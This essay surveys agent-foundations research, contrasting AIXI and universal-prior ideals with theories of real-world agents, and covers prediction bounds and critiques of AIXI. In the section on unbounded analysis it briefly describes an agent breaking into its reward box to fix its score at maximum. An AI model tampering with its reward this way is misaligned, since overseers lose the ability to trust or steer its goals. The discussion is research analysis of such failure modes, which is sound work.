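# Whether agent-foundations research should study maximally general agents or agents suited to the actual world

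## The two research targets and how the dispute arose

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that seeks a mathematical account of agents, which are systems that take in information about the world and act on it to pursue goals. Its researchers want people to be able to understand powerful AI before they have to trust it. *Agents are dangerous*, a page in the wiki of the research group Dovetail, explains that agents get particular attention because they search for plans in a general-purpose way, so only an agent's world model limits what it might try to change.

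Alex Altair, in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, compares the theory he hopes for with Newton's *Principia*, which made questions about moving objects answerable, and with the Church-Turing thesis, which did the same for questions about what computers can and cannot do. He returned to the comparison in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025). Turing wanted to understand the nature of computation so that people could build better computers, and Altair doubts that experiments played any part in Turing's 1936 paper.

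The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, produced an early agenda for the field. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that testing alone cannot justify confidence in a very capable system. They cite a genetic algorithm that was given the task of making an oscillator and instead turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. Nobody would have predicted this from a simplified simulation of the board, and a system smarter than its programmers could find much stranger solutions. They therefore want a formal statement of the problem the system is meant to solve. They compare this to computer chess, where no machine can search the full tree of possible games, but without the idea of searching a tree, nobody could say why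 a practical heuristic deserves trust.

That leaves open which agents the theory should describe. Some researchers study an ideal agent that does as well as possible across the widest definable range of environments, usually all those a computer could simulate. Others study the agents that arise and succeed in this world, such as animals, firms and trained neural networks.

### The agent-environment model

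Both groups usually start from the same model, which *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) sets out in detail. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action $a$. This produces a history, $o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 \ldots$. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible next action based on the history so far, and the environment $\mu$ likewise gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The model places no limits on how the agent or the environment works internally.

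Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player tosses two 50-cent coins and guesses how many will land heads. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the rounds, while guessing zero or two wins a quarter. With heavily biased coins, that policy could be poor, and an intelligent player would eventually notice the bias and change the guess.

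$V^\pi_\mu$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which keeps the sum finite. An agent that knows $\mu$ has nothing to learn and only needs to plan. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of agents of this kind, calls this agent AIμ and defines it as the policy with the highest $V^\pi_\mu$.

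Usually the agent does not know which environment it faces. The theorist then has to choose two more things: an environment class $\mathcal{M}$, which is the set of environments in which the agent must do well, and a prior $w$, which gives each member of the class a weight before any evidence comes in. The score of a policy is its weighted average performance,

$$\sum_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\mu)\, V^\pi_\mu ,$$

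and the ideal agent, for that class and that prior, is the policy with the highest score.

Legg and Hutter make the class of environments as large as they think reasonable. They include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They reject the larger set of all probabilistic environments because some have no finite description and most have too little structure for anything to learn. The class they keep is infinite, so its members can't all have equal weight. Each environment gets the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine. Each extra bit halves the weight, which expresses Occam's razor numerically. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives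 58 next. AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, is the policy that scores highest under this class and prior.

### Ideal for which environments?

A toy case shows how much the class of environments and the prior affect which agents count as ideal. A cold room stays warm only while its heater runs, and a thermostat signals "on" unless it reads hot. Each warm reading earns 1 point and each cold reading earns 0. Over ten cycles the thermostat collects 10 points, the most any agent could collect. (Dividing the points by ten keeps the total within the cap on reward.) The thermostat is therefore an ideal agent in a class containing only this room.

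Suppose the class also includes a second room, where the wires are crossed and "on" shuts the heater off. The thermostat gets 0 points there. A learner that tries "on" first, and changes its signal after a cold reading, gets 10 points in the ordinary room and 9 in the miswired one. A learner that tries "off" first gets 9 and 10. If the prior gives the ordinary room weight $w$, the on-first learner scores $10w + 9(1-w) = 9 + w$ and the off-first learner scores $10 - w$. So the on-first learner is the better of the two exactly when $w$ is above one half. In the ordinary room alone, it would have tied with the thermostat and never used its ability to learn.

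Legg and Hutter observe that Garry Kasparov would remain a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM machine built to play it, would need human engineers to adapt it. On their measure, Deep Blue ranks below a crude agent that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions and picks the best-looking action nine times in ten. Chess adds little to the sum because it is only one environment and its rules take a fair number of bits to write down. If the class of environments contained only chess, the ranking would reverse. A program that could learn any board game from play would beat Deep Blue over the class of all board games, though it would be useless in the cold room. In chess alone it would start with a handicap, since it would have to spend games learning how the pieces move.

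Theorists of universal agents build this relativity into their definitions. In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Sunehag and Hutter call a decision maker universal *for a class* of environments if, for any sequence of outcomes that some environment in the class would produce, the probability it gives to that sequence stays above some positive constant however long the sequence grows. Such a decision maker never rules out a member of the class that keeps matching the evidence. Dovetail's *Ideal agent* concludes that there will be no single ideal agent and that it is not yet clear which version will help most with AI safety.

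### Designers and describers

The disagreement about targets became explicit when John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, tried to explain why he and people at MIRI kept asking different questions. In *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* (2019), he gives two reasons for wanting a theory of agency. The first is to design an artificial agent that performs well in as wide an array of environments as possible and keeps its goals when it modifies itself. The second is to describe agents that already exist. Making an AI serve human values requires understanding how a thing made of atoms can want something, and how to work out what it wants from physical observation.

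These aims call for different kinds of theorem. A designer needs an existence proof that presents a design with certain desirable properties, and wants those properties to be as strong as possible, even if most agents lack them. A describer needs a characterisation, which shows that every system with certain properties must also have a certain form. Because the describer wants to cover as many agents as possible, weak properties will do, provided that real agents have them.

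Wentworth's example is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner has not yet proved or refuted. It was a large step forward for design because it showed that a reasoner with finite resources can eventually reach reasonable beliefs about logic. But it is nearly worthless as a description of existing agents. Bacteria and cats probably do not contain logical inductors, and Wentworth thinks the same of humans, though he grants that this is more debatable.

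Wentworth sorts the field's open questions in the same way. He sees how an agent can trust and hand over tasks to a successor as mainly a designer's question, and whether agent-like behaviour requires an agent-like internal structure as mainly a describer's. Some problems belong to both, especially that of an agent that is part of the world it models. He puts himself among the describers and most of MIRI's researchers on embedded agents among the designers, and he suspects that many of his disagreements with MIRI's Abram Demski come from this difference of aim. He thinks the best outcomes from AI need both kinds of research.

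Matt MacDermott's *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (2023) turned Wentworth's observation about emphasis into a division of the field. Normative work studies how an ideal agent should reason and act. MacDermott classes decision theory, logical induction and infrabayesianism (a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may all be false) as normative. The goal of descriptive work is to understand the agents people encounter. He classes Wentworth's own research as descriptive, along with shard theory, which concerns how training forms an AI's goals. The most ambitious hope for descriptive work is to infer a system's goals and its model of the world from a low-level description, such as the weights of a neural network or a cell-by-cell model of a squirrel.

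MacDermott borrows four subproblems for the normative branch from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which asks what changes when an agent is part of its environment and smaller than it. He then proposes five descriptive subproblems and matches them to the normative ones.

| Normative subproblem | What the ideal agent has to settle | Descriptive subproblem | What the modeller has to settle |
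|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Whether the causal, evidential or logical implications of a choice matter | I/O channels | Which physical events count as actions and observations |
| Embedded world-models | How to model a world bigger than itself | Internal components | What an agent contains besides goals and a world model, and how the parts work |
| Robust delegation | How to keep its successors aligned with it | Future agents | How far goals pass from an agent to its later self or its successors |
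| Subsystem alignment | How to cope with parts that have agendas of their own | Subagents and superagents | When a group of agents amounts to one agent, and how the goals relate |
| No counterpart | | Identifying agents | Which parts of the world contain agents, and how close they come to the ideal |

A normative theorist stipulates an agent at the outset, while a researcher describing real agents must first find them and then ask how accurate any mathematical model of them can be. MacDermott leaves open whether such models will be as exact as those of physics or as rough as those of economics.

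A commenter on MacDermott's post linked a paper arguing that describing agents is a harder version of designing one, since a designer needs to understand one agent and a describer needs to understand them all. MacDermott was not convinced. He replied that building a perfect chess algorithm is a different task from summarising how an arbitrary algorithm plays chess, which someone could attempt without knowing the rules. Wentworth's trade-off supports him, because a weak statement about all agents can be easier to prove than a strong statement about one. But some kinds of description are harder than design. *We are confused about agency*, a forum essay whose comments became a long debate over these questions, observes that programmers can write verifiable programs although nobody can verify arbitrary ones. Certifying the safety of whatever agent comes out of a training run is likewise harder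 than designing an agent whose safety can be verified.

Another comment on MacDermott's post shifted the dispute to the range of worlds an ideal agent must handle. DragonGod, a self-described student of the descriptive school, called normative work largely misguided for a reason that does not appear in Wentworth's 2019 post. DragonGod argued that how learnable a particular universe is, and which built-in assumptions suit it best, are empirical questions about the world we live in, and that no intelligence would be possible in a maximally disordered universe. This objection differs from the complaint that the ideal agent does not resemble real agents such as cats.

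### Choices that usually travel together

By this point researchers had conflated several choices that a theorist could make separately: whether the environment class is wide or narrow, whether the theory concerns ideal or existing agents, and whether computation is unlimited or limited. Researchers who study the maximally general agent usually choose a wide class, an ideal agent and unlimited computation, as in AIXI. Those who study actual-world agents usually choose a narrow class (this world, or worlds much like it), existing agents and limited computation.

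The traits in each package don't have to occur together. AIμ is ideal and has unlimited computation, but its class contains only one environment. Logical induction belongs to the theory of ideals but runs on finite resources. Dovetail's list of possible ideals includes the best agent that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

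A wide class can also be combined with limited computation. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) built a version of his universal agent that he claims is superior to any other agent limited to time $t$ and space $l$. Its computation time is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, which is finite, but $2^l$ exceeds $10^{30}$ when $l$ is only 100 bits. In another paper that year, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter suggested that later work could improve performance "with or without giving up universality". The founder of the universal approach therefore treated the width of the class as something a researcher might give up.

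The distinction between ideal and existing agents is also less sharp than the labels suggest. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) keep a prior over all computable universes but have the agent predict its own actions as part of the universe it lives in. They offer this ideal agent as a theoretical model of today's AI agents, because foundation models also predict actions and observations together. Altair's list of problems mixes the two approaches. He wants to prove that any process that optimises successfully across a wide range of worlds must resemble an agent. This would be the kind of theorem describers look for, but it would cover the broad class of environments that designers use. He also asks whether features of our universe such as locality and the conservation of energy would make for a richer theory.

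### What "general" means

The word "general" is similarly confusing because it has at least three uses in this literature. An agent can be general across environments, which is what Legg and Hutter measure. An agent can also be general across goals within one environment. Finally, a theory can be general across agents, which is the kind of theory Wentworth's describer wants.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, show how much the two research targets can differ. They assume an environment with finitely many states, where every state is reachable from every other and the probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice among such sequences. An agent counts as general if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone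 who can query such an agent can reconstruct how its environment works from the agent's choices alone.

The method is neat. Suppose the unknown quantity is the probability $p$ that a certain action in a certain state leads to some other state. Ask the agent to bet on a run of repeated tries: it may commit itself by its first move to "at most $k$ of the tries will lead there", or by a different first move to "more than $k$ will". A competent agent commits itself to the likelier outcome. Raise $k$ step by step, and the point at which the agent changes its bet reveals roughly what $p$ is. The error in the estimate is at most

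$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

For a flawless agent and a fifty-fifty transition, that comes to 0.1 when the agent can handle goals 51 subgoals deep, and to 0.01 at a depth of 5,001. Nobody can extract anything useful this way from an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they only partly observe, and shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

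The agent in this theorem is general across goals, but only within a single environment, and it might fail completely if the transition probabilities changed. The title's "general agents" are therefore general in a sense that Legg and Hutter's measure would barely capture. The theorem itself applies broadly, since it holds whatever the agent's architecture or training.

The two senses that concern agents are formally linked. In Legg and Hutter's model, rewards come from the environment, so changing the goal changes the environment. An agent with many goals in one world is therefore an agent facing many environments with the same dynamics, though these are still a very small subset of all computable environments. The agents also differ in practice, because those of Richens and colleagues receive their goal as an input, whereas an agent in Legg and Hutter's model must infer the goal from its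 rewards.

Current usage tends to blur the difference between competence across many environments and competence at many tasks. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), for example, describes generalist agents as acting effectively "across diverse environments and tasks". The difference matters a good deal when choosing between the research targets. Researchers who want to describe actual-world agents can use the theorem of Richens and colleagues almost unchanged, because they care about one world and the many things an agent might do in it. Those who favor studying maximally general agents would need a further argument to get from competence at many goals in one world to competence in every computable world.

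## The case for studying the maximally general agent

The maximally general agent combines a predictor with a planner. To define it, theorists measure how complex each environment is, turn that measure into a prior, use the prior to score policies, and take the policy with the highest score as the agent.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

An object's Kolmogorov complexity $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal machine, a computer that can run any program. A string of a million bits that alternates between 0 and 1 has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because few strings have programs much shorter than themselves. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than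 one string in 1,024 has a program that saves more than 10 bits.

A computable environment is a program that takes the history so far and computes the probability of each next observation and reward. Switching to another universal machine changes an environment's complexity $K(\mu)$ by at most a constant, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes unlucky choices of machine that make AIXI misbehave drastically.

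The universal prior's weights, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, must have a finite sum although there are infinitely many environments. Theorists ensure this by using a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. The codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 have this property, and their weights, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8, add up to exactly 1. No set of codes with the property can exceed that total. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, then divide each weight by the sum of them all, $Z$, so that the prior adds up to 1:

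$$w_\mu = \frac{2^{-K(\mu)}}{Z}, \qquad 0 < Z \le 1 .$$

Dividing by a number no greater than 1 cannot lower a weight, so every environment keeps at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a second construction that leads to the same probabilities, up to a constant factor. In this construction, the universal machine runs a program made of random bits. A particular program of length $l$ occurs with probability $2^{-l}$, so outputs that have short programs occur most often. The preference for simplicity follows from choosing programs at random and doesn't have to be added separately.

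In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair argues for stopping at computable environments because a person or a machine can only make predictions from a model of the world that it can compute. A wider class would contain worlds that no agent could use as hypotheses.

### A bound on prediction errors

The predictor that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 uses all these environments at once. The probability it gives to a sequence $x$ is the weighted average of the probabilities that the environments give it:

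$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x).$$

This average is called a Bayesian mixture. As data come in, environments that predicted the data well gain weight and the others lose it.

To see how well the mixture does, charge a forecaster $\log_2(1/p)$ bits whenever something happens to which the forecaster gave probability $p$. An event given even odds costs 1 bit, an event given one chance in 1,024 costs 10 bits, and a certainty costs nothing. Over a whole sequence these charges, known as log-loss, add up to $\log_2$ of one over the probability that the forecaster gave to the sequence. Now compare the mixture with a forecaster who knows the true environment $\mu$. Since $\xi(x)$ is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of those terms is $w_\mu\,\mu(x)$,

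$$\xi(x) \;\ge\; w_\mu\, \mu(x) \;\ge\; 2^{-K(\mu)}\, \mu(x).$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\xi(x)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{\mu(x)} \;\le\; K(\mu).$$

The left side is the extra loss from predicting with the mixture instead of $\mu$. The right side does not depend on the sequence's length, so the total extra loss is at most $K(\mu)$ bits even if the forecasting goes on forever.

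A two-headed coin illustrates the bound. Suppose a forecaster gives weight 1/8 to the coin having two heads and 7/8 to it being fair, and the coin does have two heads. The mixture assigns a run of $n$ heads the probability $1/8 + 7/8 \cdot 2^{-n}$. This is always above 1/8, so the total loss never reaches 3 bits. The loss is 0.83 bits on the first toss and 2.99 bits over the first ten. By then the mixture assigns another head a probability of 0.997, and all future tosses together can add only about a hundredth of a bit.

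In a deterministic environment the informed forecaster loses nothing, so the mixture's total loss is at most $K(\mu)$ bits. The mixture loses at least 1 bit every time it assigns the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so it can make that mistake at most $K(\mu)$ times. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* also puts the number of errors on the order of $K(\mu)$. Solomonoff published his first estimate for environments with an element of chance 14 years after the theory, as *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* recounts. He bounded the total squared distance between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones. In the form that Li and Teng use, the expected total is at most about $0.69\,K(\mu)$.

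For an environment with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the extra loss therefore averages at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction over a million predictions, though $K(\mu)$ may be far larger for a world as complex as ours. The guarantee requires only that some computable probability distribution produced the data, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls a very weak assumption.

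### From prediction to action

The Legg-Hutter score applies the universal prior's weights to a policy's expected reward in each environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu .$$

AIXI can maximise this sum without a separate calculation for each of infinitely many worlds, because expected reward is linear in an environment's probabilities. A policy's average value across the environments therefore equals its value in a single averaged environment, the mixture $\xi$, so AIXI can plan as if it were in $\xi$.

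Write $e_t$ for what the agent receives at step $t$ (an observation and a reward $r_t$), and $\xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$ for the probability that the mixture gives to a run of these if the agent takes the actions $a_{1:m}$. In a life that ends at step $m$, AIXI's next action is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left(r_t + \cdots + r_m\right)\, \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}).$$

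The formula describes a search of a game tree in which the agent takes the best action at each of its own turns and averages over the possible responses at each of the environment's turns. *The AIXI Architecture* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the resulting agent as an ideal scientist who also maximises reward, starting with every possible environment and narrowing the range as evidence comes in. It adds that the formula is far from a blueprint, since no program can compute the best action in general. The score is also hard to turn into a practical test because it is only asymptotically computable, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011).

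Some readers accept the broad class of environments but reject the weights assigned to them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's effort to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. This objection matters less for prediction, because the derivation above works for any prior that gives the true environment a positive weight $w_\mu$. The extra loss is then at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$, so the preference for simplicity only determines which environments the predictor learns fastest. In the intelligence score, however, the weights determine how much each environment counts, so someone who rejects Occam's razor has no reason to accept the ranking of agents.

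The $K$-bit bound also guarantees less for an agent than for a forecaster. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. The left one gives half a point of reward every time, and the agent's prior puts most of its weight on worlds in which the right one permanently ends all reward. The agent pulls the left lever forever. The bound covers only errors on the data the agent sees, so its forecasts soon become almost perfect even though it never learns what the right lever does. The right lever might have given a full point every time. So a bound on prediction errors doesn't by itself guarantee optimal actions. AIXI maximizes expected reward under its own prior, which is a weaker claim than doing well in its actual world.

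### Situations nobody foresaw

One reason for people worried about AI safety to study maximally general agents comes from the definition of intelligence that Legg and Hutter formalised. They noticed that psychologists' definitions often mention learning and adaptation. An agent that fully knew its environment would have nothing to adapt to, so they conclude that intelligence must be the ability to cope with possibilities that nobody can fully anticipate. On their account, an agent shows intelligence by how quickly it learns to solve a hard problem, whereas solving one immediately shows experience.

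Defenders of the general ideal make the same argument about guarantees. An advanced AI will meet situations its designers never listed, including some that the AI itself brings about. A guarantee that covers only the listed situations would not apply in these, where people need it most. In a 2015 post, *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares restates MIRI's doubts about testing and adds that designers will want unusually high confidence in a smarter-than-human system before they begin testing it online. If a theorem covered all computable environments, designers would not have to guess which one the system will end up in.

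This is a good reason to want an agent whose hypotheses cover a very wide range of worlds. An agent that gives the true environment zero weight can never learn it, whatever evidence it sees. But the theorem concerns prediction, so the argument supports breadth in what an agent can believe more than confidence in what it will do. The theorem is also weakest for strange environments. When an environment's shortest program is long, $K(\mu)$ is large, so the mixture may make many errors before it learns.

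### Unbounded analysis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, defends a method he calls unbounded analysis, which means working out how a program would behave even though running it would take an impossibly large computer. His main example in *unbounded analysis* is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, and correctly argued that it had a man inside. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess. Each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, he reasoned, but no chess move follows necessarily from the one before, so gears could not determine what to play. Yudkowsky considers this argument entirely wrong, though remarkably sophisticated for its time.

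Claude Shannon answered Poe in 1950 with a procedure for perfect chess. His program would search every legal continuation to the end of the game. Because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw, the search tree is finite, though far too large to search in practice. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 47 years later, after several more new ideas. So a solution that assumes unlimited computing power can leave most of the work undone. But Poe lacked even that kind of solution, and he couldn't have started on a practical program because he did not know what the program would need to do.

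Yudkowsky argues that anyone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power cannot solve it with less, and must be confused about what the problem is. He imagines a philosopher who writes formal papers on chess in which a symbol stands for the ideal goodness of a move. The papers don't explain how to compute this goodness, but no one notices until a programmer tries to write the module for it. Writing pseudocode for an impossibly large computer would reveal the omission just as well, and sooner. Yudkowsky describes AIXI as a watershed because Hutter had given the first complete specification of an unbounded agent. People could then point to exactly where an agent's goals diverged from human values, since the formula represents goals only as a reward signal.

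Soares uses the same test to find open problems. He imagines a computer the size of Jupiter and a simple goal, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. In 2015 nobody knew how to write the program. AIXI does not solve the problem, because its hypotheses are opaque programs that it checks only for the rewards they predict. Predicting rewards is enough when the score comes from a box that the agent cannot break. If the agent can open the box, the plan with the highest score is probably to break in and fix the score at its maximum. A diamond maker would instead have to look inside its model of the world, find the carbon atoms, and keep track of them after learning that atoms are made of smaller things. Setting aside limits on computing power thus exposed a problem that generality across environments does not solve.

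Yudkowsky warns that the method can go wrong by assuming the difficulty away. Suppose an agent wants to know whether it can trust a successor it is about to build. A theorist who assumes unlimited computation could let the agent simulate the successor exactly. But then the successor has to be smaller than the agent, and the original question was how an agent could trust something as capable as itself. A theorist can also put everything confusing into one term, such as "the effect of an action on the agent's own hardware", and never say how to calculate it. In both cases, he regards a paper that was very easy to write as a warning sign.

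In the comments on Soares's post, Jacob Cannell raised a more basic objection. He compared modern machine learning with computer graphics, where engineers combine approximations and judge them by experiment, and nobody looks for an exact solution to approximate. Soares replied that builders of expert systems in the 1970s could have said the same about their many special rules, and that Judea Pearl and others then replaced a whole class of those rules with probabilistic graphical models. Cannell answered that this happened in only a few domains, such as medical diagnosis, and that ad hoc expert systems dominated most other fields for decades. He thought neural networks were only then replacing them, and that most robot controllers were still expert systems.

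Another commenter argued that assuming limitless computation can lead researchers to the wrong question. An agent with infinite resources can keep a single true model of the world, and must work out what "carbon" refers to if that model contains only particles. A limited agent instead switches between several rough models, so its problem is how to keep the concept of carbon consistent across them. Soares's claim that extra computing power can't make a problem harder does not address this objection, because the commenter granted that the problem stays just as solvable and objected to where the assumption would lead researchers to look.

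Later events count against part of Soares's case. In his replies, he imagined a programmer from the future who could explain, step by step, how a system comes to build its model of the world. The alternative was a programmer who would say "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Developers have since built very capable systems in that second way, without first having a solution in principle, and Li and Teng still describe the emergence of those systems' abilities as incompletely understood. But this history strengthens his claim about safety, that building powerful systems without understanding why they work is dangerous.

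### A simple ideal that real systems may approach

The behaviour of real agents reflects accidental details, such as human evolution and a person's upbringing, or a trained network's data and architecture. AIXI can be defined in one line, and the main choices left open are the universal machine and the length of the agent's life, which is why Wyeth and Hutter describe it as an attempt at a nearly parameter-free gold standard. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* states a preference, on safety grounds, for an equation that defines general intelligence over an impressive piece of code that people poorly understand. If such an equation captures most of what matters about intelligence, researchers can study intelligence without the accidental details.

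Soares offers some evidence that the AIXI equation contains useful ideas. He says the founders of DeepMind saw four signs that it was time to work on general AI, one of which was the completion of Shane Legg's thesis on how to solve reinforcement learning in principle. Theory gave the engineers of both DeepMind and Deep Blue a clear idea of what they were approximating, though DeepMind's founders did not try to implement AIXI and Deep Blue's builders did not try to search the full tree of chess.

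The consequences of a simple definition can be very hard to work out. Hutter published his paper on AIXI in 2000, but it was 2015 before he and Leike showed how badly AIXI could behave with an unlucky choice of universal machine. AIXI is easy to state and to argue about because its equation is simple, but that simplicity doesn't establish how much of the behaviour of real agents it captures.

One answer is that AI systems may get closer to the ideal as they improve. Developers train language models mainly to minimise log-loss on the next piece of text. Li and Teng explain that if the training data come from many tasks, each drawn with a certain probability, the predictor with the lowest possible loss is the Bayesian mixture of those tasks, weighted by those probabilities. If the tasks were all computable environments and the probabilities were those of the universal prior, the best predictor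 would be Solomonoff's. Grau-Moya and colleagues applied this idea in 2024 by training neural networks on the output of programs with limited length and running time. Relaxing those limits, adding data and using larger networks would move the trained predictors closer to universal prediction.

Ordinary language models may also have moved in this direction without anyone aiming for it. In a comment on *Agent foundations*, Cole Wyeth writes that he predicted such models would forecast the universal distribution reasonably well from context alone, and that they apparently do, though he calls the evidence very loose.

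Li and Teng show that a trained predictor can be close to the ideal mixture on average but much worse in some environments. Let $\eta$ be the number of bits by which the predictor's expected loss exceeds the mixture's. Averaged over environments according to the prior, the extra prediction error is at most of the order of $\eta$. In a single environment $\mu$, it can be as large as $\eta\, 2^{K(\mu)}$, up to a constant factor, and they prove that this worst case occurs for infinitely many environments. If $\eta$ is a thousandth of a bit, this is about 1 when $K(\mu)$ is 10 bits and about a million when $K(\mu)$ is 30 bits.

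The proof takes a history to which the mixture assigns extremely low probability and replaces the predictor's next thousand forecasts after that history with coin tosses. This barely changes the average loss, because the history hardly ever occurs. But in an environment that always produces that history, all thousand forecasts are useless.

This matters for the argument about situations nobody foresaw, because a system can have nearly ideal training loss and still fail badly in rare environments, which are the ones where people wanted the guarantee. Li and Teng conclude that developers should add data for tasks that are important but rare in training, but developers can do this only if they know which tasks those are.

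### One formalism for the field's disputes

Wyeth, of the University of Waterloo, makes a different kind of case, about how the field should organise itself. In the introduction to his sequence of essays *AIXI Agent foundations*, he proposes the theory of AIXI as a central paradigm for agent foundations. Most of the field's research programmes build their own mathematics, so they have difficulty using each other's results, but nearly all the researchers know at least a little about AIXI. Many of them reject it, usually for reasons that nobody has written down as a theorem. Wyeth wants them to prove those objections within the theory. A proof that AIXI fails in some situation would identify the assumption responsible, which might reveal something about the alignment problem.

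His paper with Hutter is an example of what he has in mind. AIXI treats its own actions as coming from outside the world it models, which critics regard as a serious flaw. The most direct repair is to have the universal prior predict actions and observations together as a single sequence. Researchers usually assumed this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter point out that nobody had proved it. They tried the repair on about the simplest environment possible, one that echoes each of the agent's actions back as its reward. They showed that for some sequences of actions, the repaired predictor never settles on this rule. The probability it gives to an unbroken run of echoes falls to zero as the run gets longer, whereas in AIXI's usual mixture that probability always stays above a positive constant.

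They then rescaled the predictor so that its probabilities add up to 1 at every step, because the universal prior leaves some probability unassigned when a program may stop producing output. With this small change, the predictor learns any deterministic environment whatever the actions, but whether it also learns environments that involve chance is an open question. The failure may also be less serious than it sounds, because no program can generate the actions that cause it, and nobody knows whether the repaired agent would ever choose them. Critics had suspected that the repair would fail, and the paper identified a specific case in which it does.

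Leike and Hutter's paper supports Wyeth's point, though less comfortably, because they describe their results as "entirely negative". Hutter invented AIXI, and the shared mathematics allowed him and Leike to show that its optimality was much weaker than people had hoped.

Wyeth has since softened his defence of AIXI. He first presented it as a set of rebuttals to nearly all criticisms of AIXI, which he now calls a drastic overstatement. He now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough. He has also changed his mind about a criticism from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that some short programs simulate entire universes, whose inhabitants might deliberately skew the predictions of anyone relying on the universal prior. Wyeth at first thought this argument weak. He now considers it plausible, but a needlessly complicated example of how a bad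 prior can keep an agent from exploring.

The revision changes what AIXI is good for. If the critics are mostly right, AIXI is a poor model of an advanced AI, and it is useful because it shows precisely where a clean theory fails. That is enough to support Wyeth's claim about method, but it is a weaker reason for the rest of the field to adopt AIXI as a common starting point, since researchers can compare their ideas with AIXI without building on it. Altair, for example, wants to model agents as parts of a larger system, and he finds AIXI useful for comparison but not sufficient for that purpose.

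### What the comparison with Turing supports

Altair's comparison between agent foundations and the theory of computation is the best-known historical argument for working this way. People worked out what computers could do, and designed programming languages that could express any computation, before they built machines to run them. Altair thinks that Charles Babbage's contemporaries could also have developed the theory of computation if they had urgently needed it, without first inventing the transistor. In Altair's view, Archimedes could not have, because nothing in his experience would have pointed him to the right concepts. According to *Agent foundations*, researchers today are in Babbage's position, because they have spent their lives among agents but don't yet understand the information they already have.

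Commenters on Altair's essay questioned whether Turing had set out to help people build better computers. One thought that Turing's practical work grew out of his theory. Another recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing designed his machines to settle a problem in pure mathematics, in which David Hilbert had asked for a mechanical method of deciding whether any given logical statement is provable. Altair replied that he was not very confident of his version. If the commenters are right, the example still shows that theory can come long before the technology, but not that people can produce such a theory on purpose because they will need it, as agent foundations is trying to do.

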